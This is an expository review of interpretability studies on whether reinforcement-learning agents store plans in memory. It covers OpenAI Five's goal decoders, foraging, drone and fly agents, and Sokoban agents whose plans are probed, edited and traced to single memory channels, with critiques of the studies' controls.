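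The office robot studied by Janny and colleagues depends on its memory much less than the blind agents do. A probe could reconstruct the 3 × 3 metres around the robot from its memory, but when the researchers erased the whole memory every 3 seconds, success fell only from 100 to 75 percent. The robot lost track of where it had already looked and got stuck. The researchers found no evidence of correct long-term plans. Even the standard runs erased the memory when the robot was within 2 metres of the goal, because success was only 40 percent without that erasure.

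Ordinary recurrent memories can hold more spatial information than agents learn to store from reward alone. In *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021), extra training on spatial predictions raised a sighted recurrent agent's success rate from 16.7 to 43.0 percent. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the memory itself. In environments with stairs, agents with its spatial units succeeded more than twice as often as agents with standard LSTMs or GRUs. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* proposes map-forming architectures as a next step for its foraging agents, whose future positions can also be decoded from memory. The blind agents may have had an advantage in building a map because their sensors give their exact position in one fixed set of coordinates. Every bump therefore already has a place on the map,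 whereas a sighted agent has to work out how views from different positions fit together.

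## Goals decoded ahead of time in OpenAI Five and later agents

The blind agents' memories held little about the route ahead, but the memory of a much larger agent seems to hold more about what it will do. OpenAI Five is a team of networks that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders that could predict from OpenAI Five's memory which buildings a team would attack, 30 to 90 seconds in advance. They call this evidence of planning.

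In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's towers and then the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, in which a separate copy of the same network controls each hero. The network is built around an LSTM with 4,096 units and chooses an action 7.5 times a second, so a typical 45-minute game lasts about 20,000 steps.

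### Two seconds of training signal

Training adjusts a network's weights by tracing errors back through the calculations that produced them. In OpenAI Five, this tracing stopped after 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. If a hero's network stored the fact that a tower was undefended and used it a minute later, training could not trace an error back to the step that stored it. This makes it puzzling that the agent could learn to keep a goal in memory for that long.

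Rewards are less of a problem. The network also estimates future reward at every step, so an action can earn credit as soon as it improves the estimate, long before the tower falls. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead this reaches with

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With the γ of 1 − 1/6300 that Raiman and colleagues report, H is about 14 minutes. Lengthening the horizon of an already skilled agent raised its win rate, up to the longest horizons Berner and colleagues tried, of 6 to 12 minutes. That shows the agent can learn which actions pay off much later, but not that it stores a goal in the meantime.

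It might store one anyway, because the same weights apply at every step, and a memory that survives 16 steps may survive many more. But a small difference in how fast the memory fades has a large effect over longer periods. An element that loses 1 percent of its value per step keeps 85 percent over 16 steps but only 10 percent over 30 seconds. One that loses 0.1 percent per step keeps 98 percent over 16 steps and 80 percent over 30 seconds. The two look almost equally good over the 16 steps that training covers.

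The agent may also not need to store a goal. At each step it receives about 16,000 values describing what its team can see. A hero walking toward a tower gets closer with each step, so attacking that tower tends to remain the best choice, and the agent can choose it again each time without remembering its earlier choice. Raiman and colleagues reason that the LSTM's memory is one of the only mechanisms that could keep actions consistent over long stretches, but the state of the game could also do this.

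### Labels that count down to an event

The decoders are small multi-layer networks that take the LSTM's hidden state as input. For a milestone, such as destroying a tower, the training label at step t is

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For rewards, such as those for kills, the label is a running sum, yₜ = γ yₜ₊₁ + xₜ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and events occur at steps 4 and 6, with none afterwards. Working backwards from step 6 gives:

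| Step | xₜ | Milestone label | Reward label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The milestone label rises toward 1 as the next event approaches and does not count the one after it, while the reward label adds the two together. The real decoders used a γ of 1 − 1/900, which gives a label of 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90.

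The training system handled games in slices of 34 seconds, so most of these events lay beyond the end of the slice. Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing outcome. If that prediction is 0.6 and no tower falls within the slice, the label at the start of the slice is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. This lets the decoder learn about events it never sees in the same slice, but errors in its predictions also enter its training labels. An output of 0.45 could mean either that a tower will certainly fall in about 95 seconds or that it has an even chance of falling in about 12.

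### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 games to choose the threshold at which an output counts as a prediction, then tested the decoders on 1,000 other games that the agent played against itself. They compared versions of the agent from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives improved until the last version, 56,000. The decoders also made correct predictions earlier with later versions of the agent. This measure of timing is generous because it uses the first correct prediction of each event, even if the decoder changed its prediction afterwards.

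They also displayed the predictions during the two games against the champions. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. When the team got there 27 seconds later, the prediction also included a tower in the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

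An agent that had planned an attack and then called it off would produce this sequence, but so would a decoder that had learned that heroes usually attack an undefended tower nearby and often don't attack when they face a defender.

### Forecasting an event and intending it

The same decoders also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings and when a hero was likely to die, though the agent presumably intends neither. In one example, the death prediction rose as opponents closed in on a hero, then fell as the hero escaped. The memory held enough information about the danger to support a forecast. The forecasts of attacks on enemy towers could likewise rest on information about the situation rather than an intention to attack.

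Raiman and colleagues do not report a control decoder given only the current observation. The decoder's improvement over training can't replace that control, because a better agent may both represent the present situation better and behave more predictably. The five heroes offer another control, since they receive nearly identical observations but have separate memories. If a hero's destination could be predicted much better from its own memory than from a teammate's, the shared observation could not explain the difference, although it might arise because each network analyses its own hero's situation more closely.

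In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran the first kind of control on Sokoban agents. They gave one predictor the current board and action, and gave another the agent's internal values as well. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right. For MuZero, which searches through simulated moves before acting, adding the most-explored simulated sequence raised accuracy from 40 to 87 percent. For a recurrent agent with no such search, adding the hidden state raised accuracy moderately.

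An agent with no recurrent memory also brought a moderate gain, even though its internal values come entirely from the current board and can't include an intention kept from earlier. The recurrent agent's gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent stores a plan. Chung and colleagues give two possible explanations for both gains: the internal values contain plans, or they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. An observation-only decoder is thus a weak control if it has too little data or capacity to work out what the agent's network has already computed.

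Their other method was to run a copy of each agent in a learned simulation of the game and give the predictor the result. This worked better for the recurrent and memoryless agents than reading explicit plans did for the planning agents. So an agent's next five actions can be highly predictable even if it has no memory to store them in. The internal values did not help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square, probably because the square had no effect on reward.

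Another problem is that a powerful decoder may do some of the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this by decoding ten actions at once from a fixed set of internal values, using decoders of several capacities. Even then, a decoder may predict later actions correctly just by extending the current movement, for example by predicting that an agent moving right will keep moving right.

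### Foraging agents and their future positions

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* have to survive in a 96 × 96 grid while seeing only a 9 × 11 window around themselves. They eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. After exploring, they return to feeding places fairly directly. Across 7,978 choices of where to return, they favoured places they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows. Replacing their 512-element GRU with a network without memory made them much worse at the task.

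The researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position from its hidden state, using the first 75 percent of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The decoders predicted position relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The researchers based the chance level on how far the agent moves on average, and interpreted the result as support for long-range memory and planning.

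A decoder could beat that level from the agent's current position alone. The agent starts in the centre of a bounded arena, so if it is 40 squares east of the centre, it can go at most a few squares further east but more than 80 west. It also returns to its starting point from time to time. If agents typically drift 20 percent of the way back over some interval, the decoder could guess 32 squares east without any information about the agent's intentions. Testing a decoder that received only the current position and the visible window would show how much of the result this explains, but the paper reports no such comparison.

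The training method gives another reason for caution. These agents had an extra output that learned to predict their current position, and without it, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. So reward alone did not produce a decodable position code, and the decoded future positions may be by-products of that code. However, the ablation doesn't rule out a stored intention, because a decoder can't recover future coordinates from an agent that intends to go north but doesn't know where it is.

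### A drone and a simulated fly

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) probed a simulated drone that must reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. The drone receives delayed, noisy readings of at most three aircraft, and its destination disappears from its input for 40 of every 45 steps. Its actor network, which chooses the turns, has a 64-unit LSTM. The probes make predictions from weighted sums of the LSTM's hidden state. A score of 0 means a probe does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

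| Quantity decoded | Score |
|---|---|
| The drone's position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft now | 0.72 |
| The same distance 1 second ahead | 0.70 |
| The same distance 3 seconds ahead | 0.69 |
| Next action | 0.91 |

The probe for the next action scores highest but is the least informative, because the network computes that action from the same hidden state. The probe for the drone's position is not clear evidence of memory either, because the current input includes the drone's distances from the edges of the flight area. Conrad and colleagues interpret the future distances as information about how the encounter is developing and do not claim that the drone stores a plan. They tested the probes on separate flights but report no probe of the current observation or of an untrained network.

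Conrad and colleagues altered the memory, but only by replacing all of it at once. In some flights, a supervisor took over the steering for a while before handing control back. The researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged, and the later collision rate rose by 4.6 percent. The contents of the memory therefore affect how the drone flies, but the experiment does not show whether the decoded distances, or anything like a plan, caused the extra collisions.

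Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough controls in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained LSTM agents to control a simulated fruit fly without external reward, then predicted whether each turn would be left or right from network activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. As controls, they made the same predictions from the fly's movement in that period, ran decoders on the raw body-sensor input, and tested networks with random weights.

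For an agent trained with the DIAYN method, network activity predicted 82.1 percent of turns and movement alone predicted 74.7 percent, with left and right turns weighted equally. For another agent, movement alone predicted 92.2 percent. A score of 82 percent would look like much stronger evidence of an internal plan without the movement baseline.

Even the remaining gap of 7.4 points may not reflect a stored intention. DIAYN gives the agent one of 50 arbitrary labels and rewards it for behaving in a way that reveals which label it has. The experimenters then feed this label into the LSTM at every step of a 30-minute run, which is what makes the agent's strategy last. If one label leads to mostly left turns and another to mostly right turns, a decoder can do well by recognising the label.

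The real flies used for comparison present a similar difficulty. One turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Based on the published counts, a predictor that knew only which fly was walking would score 63 percent, close to the 66.5 percent that Kutscher and colleagues obtained from brain activity.

### Why the decoders do not identify elements

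| Study | Main comparison for the forecasts | Change made to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Raiman and colleagues | Earlier versions of the agent | None |
| Chung and colleagues | Current board and action | None |
| *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* | Average distance moved | None |
| Conrad and colleagues | None reported | Whole memory replaced |
| Kutscher and colleagues | Movement, raw input and random networks | None |

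None of these studies traces a forecast to the elements responsible for the behaviour. OpenAI Five's decoders combine the whole hidden state through several layers, and Raiman and colleagues don't rank the units. The foraging study comes closest, because it shows the decoder's weight for each of the 512 elements. Elements used for past and future positions overlapped, but less at longer intervals, especially in networks with most of their connections removed.

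Those weights describe the decoder, not the agent's decisions. Suppose one element equals the agent's position plus its hunger, and another equals its hunger alone. The best decoder of position subtracts the second from the first, so both get equally large weights, although the second contains no information about position. A large weight also doesn't show that the agent uses the element, just as a high rank in iSEE's ranking didn't show this for the household agents.

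A causal test for OpenAI Five would swap the heroes' memories between two moments when the visible situation is nearly the same but the decoders predict attacks on different towers. If the teams still attacked their original targets, then probably either the predictions came from small differences in the situation, or new observations overwrote the swapped memories before they could affect the attack.

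## A Sokoban agent steered by rewriting its plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read the intended routes of an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban from its memory, wrote in different ones, and checked whether the agent took them. None of the decoding studies changed a decoded goal to see whether the agent would pursue the new one.

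### Why greedy moves fail

A Sokoban player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step.

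Suppose a corridor has a target at its entrance, with a box next to that target, and a second box and target at its far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the near box out of the way, deal with the far box, and then come back for the near one.

In Sokoban, unlike in the Doom mazes, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need memory to recall what has gone out of view. Its memory is useful mainly for carrying unfinished calculations from one step to the next.

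### A memory laid out like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent's network, which they call a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is built from convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them by

c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ tanh(W ∗ x)

h_new = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here c is the cell state, h is the layer's output, and x combines the encoded board with earlier outputs of this layer and a neighbouring one. The gates f, i and o control how much the layer forgets, adds and outputs. ∗ means the layer applies the same small table of weights at every square, using only the values at that square and its eight neighbours.

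Most of these studies use DRC(3,3), which has three such layers and runs the full stack three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence. Each update can carry information one square further, so details about a distant box can travel up to nine squares per move. The network also passes around summaries of the whole board, but these do not record where things are. On an 8 × 8 board, the three cell states contain 6,144 numbers.

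After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99 percent of unseen levels from the standard set. A version with ordinary LSTM layers, whose memory has no grid, solved 74 percent. Guez and colleagues then forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. The DRC agents' success rate rose by about 5 percent, while a simpler ordinary LSTM showed no such gain. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from updates to the hidden state. The experiment doesn't show whether the hidden state contains a plan.

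To select the harder levels, the researchers trained a smaller DRC whose memory they cleared at every step. It still solved about 95 percent of easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those it failed ten times. The benefit of extra thinking time therefore appears on levels selected because an agent without lasting memory could not solve them.

### Reading a plan one square at a time

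The agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a DRC(3,3) that solves 97.3 percent of unseen standard levels. They guessed that its plan would consist of labels attached to squares, and chose two to look for:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Either label can also be "never", meaning that the event will not happen again in the episode. Suppose four squares lie in a row, and the agent is about to walk right and push a box onto a target:

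| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Agent | Empty | Box | Target |
| Agent next enters from | Never | Left | Left | Never |
| Box next leaves toward | Never | Never | Right | Never |

The labels cover only future events, so once the agent steps onto square 2, that square's first label becomes "never". This also means the researchers can fill in the labels only after watching the whole episode.

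Their main probes predict a square's label from a weighted sum of the 32 cell-state numbers at that square. Larger probes use the 3 × 3 block around it, and control probes get the raw contents of the same squares. Because most squares are labelled "never", the researchers used the F1 score instead of accuracy. It is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Averaging their published scores over the five labels gives:

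| What the probe receives | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Memory at nine squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw contents of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw contents of nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Adding the neighbours roughly doubles the score for raw contents but adds only 1 to 8 points for the memory. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores each label mostly at the square it describes.

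The raw-board control is weak, since no weighted sum of nine squares could compute a route across the board. Earlier versions of the agent provide better evidence that training produced the labels. The probes' scores rose mostly during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, when the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves.

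### Improving the plan before moving

To see how this map develops, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the one-square probes predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the passes went on.

A second experiment used corridors like the one described above, with 80 levels for each length. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of 2 squares. It needed one extra step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14, or about one extra step (three passes) for every four squares added. In the published examples, the decoded route grows backward from the far end. When it reaches the entrance, the plan to push the near box onto the target disappears.

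In other examples, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues interpret this as a search in which the network evaluates possible routes, but these are selected examples from handmade levels, and a process that extends one route until it hits an obstacle could look much the same.

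### Writing in a longer route

Each probe has a vector of 32 weights, w_k, for each label k. Its score for the label is the weighted sum w_k · g, where g is the cell state at the square. To write a label into the memory, the researchers added its vector:

g′ = g + w_k

Suppose g has two numbers instead of 32 and equals (0.6, 0.1), the weights for "right" are (1, 2), and the weights for "never" are (2, −1). The scores are 0.8 for "right" and 1.1 for "never", so the probe predicts "never". Adding the weights for "right" to g gives (1.6, 2.1). This raises the score for "right" to 5.8 and leaves the score for "never" at 1.1, so the probe now predicts "right".

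The researchers then tested whether the agent's behaviour changed too. They used two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the agent can take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In the other, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short option.

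At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares along the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, but only until the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent routes | Random control | Box routes | Random control |
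|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The figures are averages over five sets of vectors, and the control's standard deviations are very large. For agent routes, at least one of the five random sets in each layer must have worked on more than half of the levels. This may be because there are only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one tends to send the agent down the other. The result is clearest for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors rarely worked.

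### Why a complete route says more than one move

The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, but after a successful edit the agent made a coherent series of moves. In the published examples, the decoded plan after four steps follows the long route, so the network seems to have filled in the rest of the route. An agent that had only been pushed onto the first square could normally have turned back and taken the short route.

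However, the "never" vectors stayed on the short route throughout the episode, so the network may have treated those squares as blocked and found the shortest remaining route at each step. When the researchers left out these vectors, success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for agent routes. The 98.8 percent success rate therefore depends heavily on blocking the short route. The box results have lower success rates but are better evidence that the memory holds a route the agent plans to follow.

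Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solves without extra thinking time. The researchers wrote in a single label, saying either that the agent would step into the entrance or that it would push the near box aside. They stopped writing it in as soon as the agent moved that box. Some of these edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, so they did more than disrupt the agent. In layer 2, the agent label was highly successful, while the box label did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box label worked better. But the difficult choice is over once the near box is out of the way, so the edits may have worked by changing one decision with lasting consequences.

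### A stricter edit on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for similar labels. Their probes combine the cell states and outputs of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. On hard levels, the probes scored 0.864 for box directions and 0.723 for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

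They also made the edit more precise. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises a label's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the part of the memory being edited and p is the probe's weight vector. In the two-number example, raising the score for "right" from 0.8 to 4.8 means adding only 0.8 times the vector for "right". If the score is already 4.8 or more, the edit adds nothing. The edit also sets the scores for the other labels to zero.

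On about 24,000 test points from hard levels, this changed a box's direction as intended 49.3 percent of the time. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box edits tended to fail when the new direction would get a box stuck, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without getting a box stuck. For boxes, this happened 82.5 percent of the time. The higher figure is not evidence for their explanation, because three independent attempts with a 49.3 percent chance each would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time.

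The gap between 7.1 and 98.8 percent for the agent's own movements may be due to differences between the experiments. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route on simple levels with one obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, and they point out that the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. Both groups also suspect that the network mainly plans how the boxes will move and works out the agent's movements from that. If so, changing the agent's direction while leaving the box plan intact should have little effect on a hard level.

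Taufeeque and colleagues also tested what happens when the editing stops. On a nearly empty board, they directed a box for four steps and the agent followed, but when they stopped, it switched to a shorter route. The same happened in most cases where they had written in an inefficient plan. On one handmade level with two equally good paths, however, labels written into memory only at the first step committed the agent to the chosen path.

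### Walking in circles to gain time

The same agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. This lowers its score, so Taufeeque and colleagues asked why training had not removed the behavior. They collected 13,702 of these loops and found that most began within the first five steps of a level. They think the agent is waiting for a better plan before it makes moves it can't undo.

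On hard levels, the box probe scored 0.51 at the start of a loop and 0.68 at the same point in other episodes. Its score then rose by 0.96 points per step on a 100-point scale during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. This comparison alone is not convincing, because loops may be more common on difficult levels, where the plan starts worse and has more room to improve.

The experiments that replaced the loops are better evidence. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the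 total time they spent on the two stayed about the same.

Extra time seems to help the agent mainly by preventing greedy mistakes. On levels that it solved only when given six extra steps, without those steps it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The researchers found no clear sign that the agent's memory records when it is pausing, though the pauses look like a strategy. A probe for this scored 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering yes. The agent may simply pause when its box plan is incomplete.

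*Pacing outside the box*, a post by the same team, calls the agent a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The paper makes a narrower claim. It reports that a plan influences the agent's behaviour, but concludes, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing several plans and picking the best. The researchers could not find separate values for competing plans, and the number of extra steps a level required was only weakly related to how much work a standard search program needed to solve it.

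### Handmade levels, chosen labels and a convenient layout

Taufeeque and colleagues object that the earlier interventions used simple, handmade levels. The 200 levels of each type also come from only 25 designs, which limits their variety. Taufeeque and colleagues' own test uses difficult standard levels, but it only partly answers the objection because it measures whether a box moves in the chosen direction, not whether the agent completes a different route. A stronger test would be to write a complete alternative route into the agent's memory on such levels, stop editing, and measure how much of the route the agent follows.

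A second problem is that researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. In Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the agent-direction label that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found that a version limited to the next 16 steps worked better, but they think it only correlates with what the agent uses. The Sokoban labels have stronger support because editing the agent's representations of them changes its behaviour. Even so, the "never" vector might work by making an open square look like a wall. Applying a probe for walls to the edited squares would test this.

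The grid layout also makes the agent unusually easy to study, because researchers know where to read and write each label, as they did with the maze agent's channel 55. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that many other networks will not store information square by square. They found similar labels in two DRC agents with different layer arrangements, and in a ResNet, a network that processes each board from scratch.

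The ResNet also changed routes when they edited its first layer. So, as with the maze network, a successful edit doesn't prove that an agent remembers its plan. The evidence that the DRC's memory carries its plan forward is that the plan improves while the board stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such improvement over time in their own ResNet.

Each of these edits changes many memory elements at once, because a label is a direction across at least 32 elements at one square, and rerouting the agent meant changing several squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler representation in their later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in which single channels encode the plan.

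## Sokoban plans read from single memory channels

The Sokoban probes combine at least 32 memory elements to read one arrow of the agent's plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues show that much of the plan is also readable in single channels, without a probe. In a "path channel", a high value at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. One channel might mark all the planned pushes to the right, and another all those down.

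A channel has 100 elements on a 10 × 10 board, so these plans are not held in single elements. Unlike the studies of Doom, household and blind agents, the Sokoban work also traced the weights that write and read these channels.

### Labels for 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their DRC(3,3) agent by hand and sorted them into groups. To check the labels, they estimated each channel's values by regression from 5 facts about the present board, such as where the targets are, and 12 about future moves, such as whether a box will move right from the square. The last two columns give the average correlation between the estimated and actual values, in percent.

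| Group | Channels | What high or low values mark | All 17 facts | Present facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 66 | 21 |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 51 | 13 |
| Combined | 29 | Planned moves in several directions | 48 | 23 |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's coming move | (in the row for agent movement) | |
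| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 77 | 71 |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing clear | 40 | 16 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. For box movement, the present board alone explains little of the channels' activity, and adding future moves triples the correlation. This probably understates the fit, because the channels can also hold routes that the agent considers and drops, and those routes don't appear in the record of its actual moves.

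Adding future moves raises the correlation for the unlabelled channels by 25 points, the same gain as for the combined channels. By this measure, the unlabelled channels carry about as much information about the future as channels that count as part of the plan. Some labels are also imprecise. One channel in the combined group responds more strongly to targets than to future box positions, and the published notes on individual channels contain several question marks.

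Some path channels mark a planned move with a negative value, and many are offset, so the value for one square appears a square or two away. An analyst has to correct for both before the arrows line up with the board.

### From the plan to the next move

The box channels come first in the chain that leads to an action. To push a box down from a square, the agent must stand on the square above it and move down, so the weights copy the values of a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. The agent channels then add the agent's route to the box.

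The agent channels hold arrows all over the board, but only the arrow on the agent's square matters for the next move. Four next-action channels, one for each direction, isolate that arrow. Some of their inputs subtract box moves from agent moves, which cancels arrows elsewhere, and another input marks where the agent is. Four more channels each take the strongest value from one next-action channel and copy it to every square. The final layers read the action from these four channels.

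The next-action channels therefore correspond to a local decision, and the path channels to a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tested both kinds of channel by editing them and counting how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The table compares these results with those from the probes in their earlier paper.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| The two kinds of next-action channel | 99.7% and 98.9% |
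| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using a probe | 82.5% at best, 49.3% on average |
| Agent directions, using a probe | 20.7% at best, 7.1% on average |

The near-perfect scores for next-action channels confirm that the final layers rely on them. The scores are less informative about memory because these channels are the last stage before the action, much like the elements that tracked the Doom agent's turns.

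For the "at best" figures, the probe had three attempts at each change, whereas the edits to next-action channels had one, aimed at a randomly chosen action. If the edits to path channels also had only one attempt, the averages are the fairer comparison, and the advantage of using channels over probes is much larger than the difference between 86.3 and 82.5.

The lower score for agent movement fits the chain above. If an analyst changes only the agent channels, the box channels can copy the old plan back on the next pass. The agent's route also depends on the boxes for much of a level, because the agent has to get behind each box before pushing it.

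### What the channels carry from step to step

Editing a channel shows that it can control behaviour, but not how much the agent depends on what the channel has kept from earlier steps. Deleting channels would not show this either, because the hidden state holds the current board as well as the past. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with its average at the start of every step, the agent solved no levels. Removing just one of the object channels changed the agent's play on 18 of 20 levels, even though each new image shows where the targets are.

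They therefore removed only the carried-over information, by replacing a channel's contents with values that the network computes in a single step. The channel still described the board but kept nothing from earlier steps. The drops below are relative to the unaltered agent, which solves 76.6 percent of levels of this difficulty.

| Channels that lost their history | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved (approximate) |
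|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | 45% |

The last row compares equal numbers of path channels and other channels, since the path channels might otherwise seem more important just because there are more of them. In that comparison, losing the history of the path channels lowers performance about four times as much as losing that of the others.

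The size of the drop may still overstate how much a Sokoban player needs a stored plan. A separately trained network with no recurrent memory solves 59.4 percent of these levels. The altered agent solves fewer, perhaps because it never learned to play without its history, or because new values in some channels are inconsistent with old values in others. The 10.5 percent also shows that the other channels carry something useful. The next-action channels are among these 37, which suggests that the agent largely recomputes each local decision from a stored plan.

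Most of the plan survives because the recurrent weights rewrite the arrows from the last pass, and the same weights can also extend or erase a route. This differs from how a nearly shut gate keeps a value in a GRU. When the researchers fixed the forget gates at their average values, performance fell by only 2.7 percent. It fell by 21.3 percent when they replaced the cell states with their averages at the start of each step.

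### A small board worked by hand

Suppose a box is at a1 and a target at d3:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Box | | | |
| **2** | | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| **3** | | | | Target |

There are also walls to the right of column d and below row 3, and the agent can walk above row 1 and to the left of column a. The box has to go down twice and then right three times.

The weights that process the image place the first arrows by activating a direction at the box and the pushes that would bring a box onto the target. Small tables of weights called "plan extension kernels" then add more arrows by connecting the path channels at neighbouring squares. If "right" is active at b1, a push would bring the box to c1, so the kernels also activate "right" at c1. They also work in reverse. If "right" is active at c3, the box must first get to c3, so they activate "right" at b3.

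| Pass | New arrows from the box | New arrows from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a1 right, a1 down | c3 right |
| 1 | b1 right, a2 down | b3 right |
| 2 | c1 right | a3 right |
| 3 | Blocked at d1 | |

On pass 2, the push down from a2 brings the box to a3, where "right" is already active. This connects the two ends, so the arrows now form a complete route of five pushes.

The route along row 1 reaches a dead end at d1. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the extension weights pass these back along the route just as they pass positive values forward, so the arrows fade at c1, then b1, then a1. The agent's output gates make this possible because they range from −1 to 1 and can reverse a value's sign as well as reduce its size.

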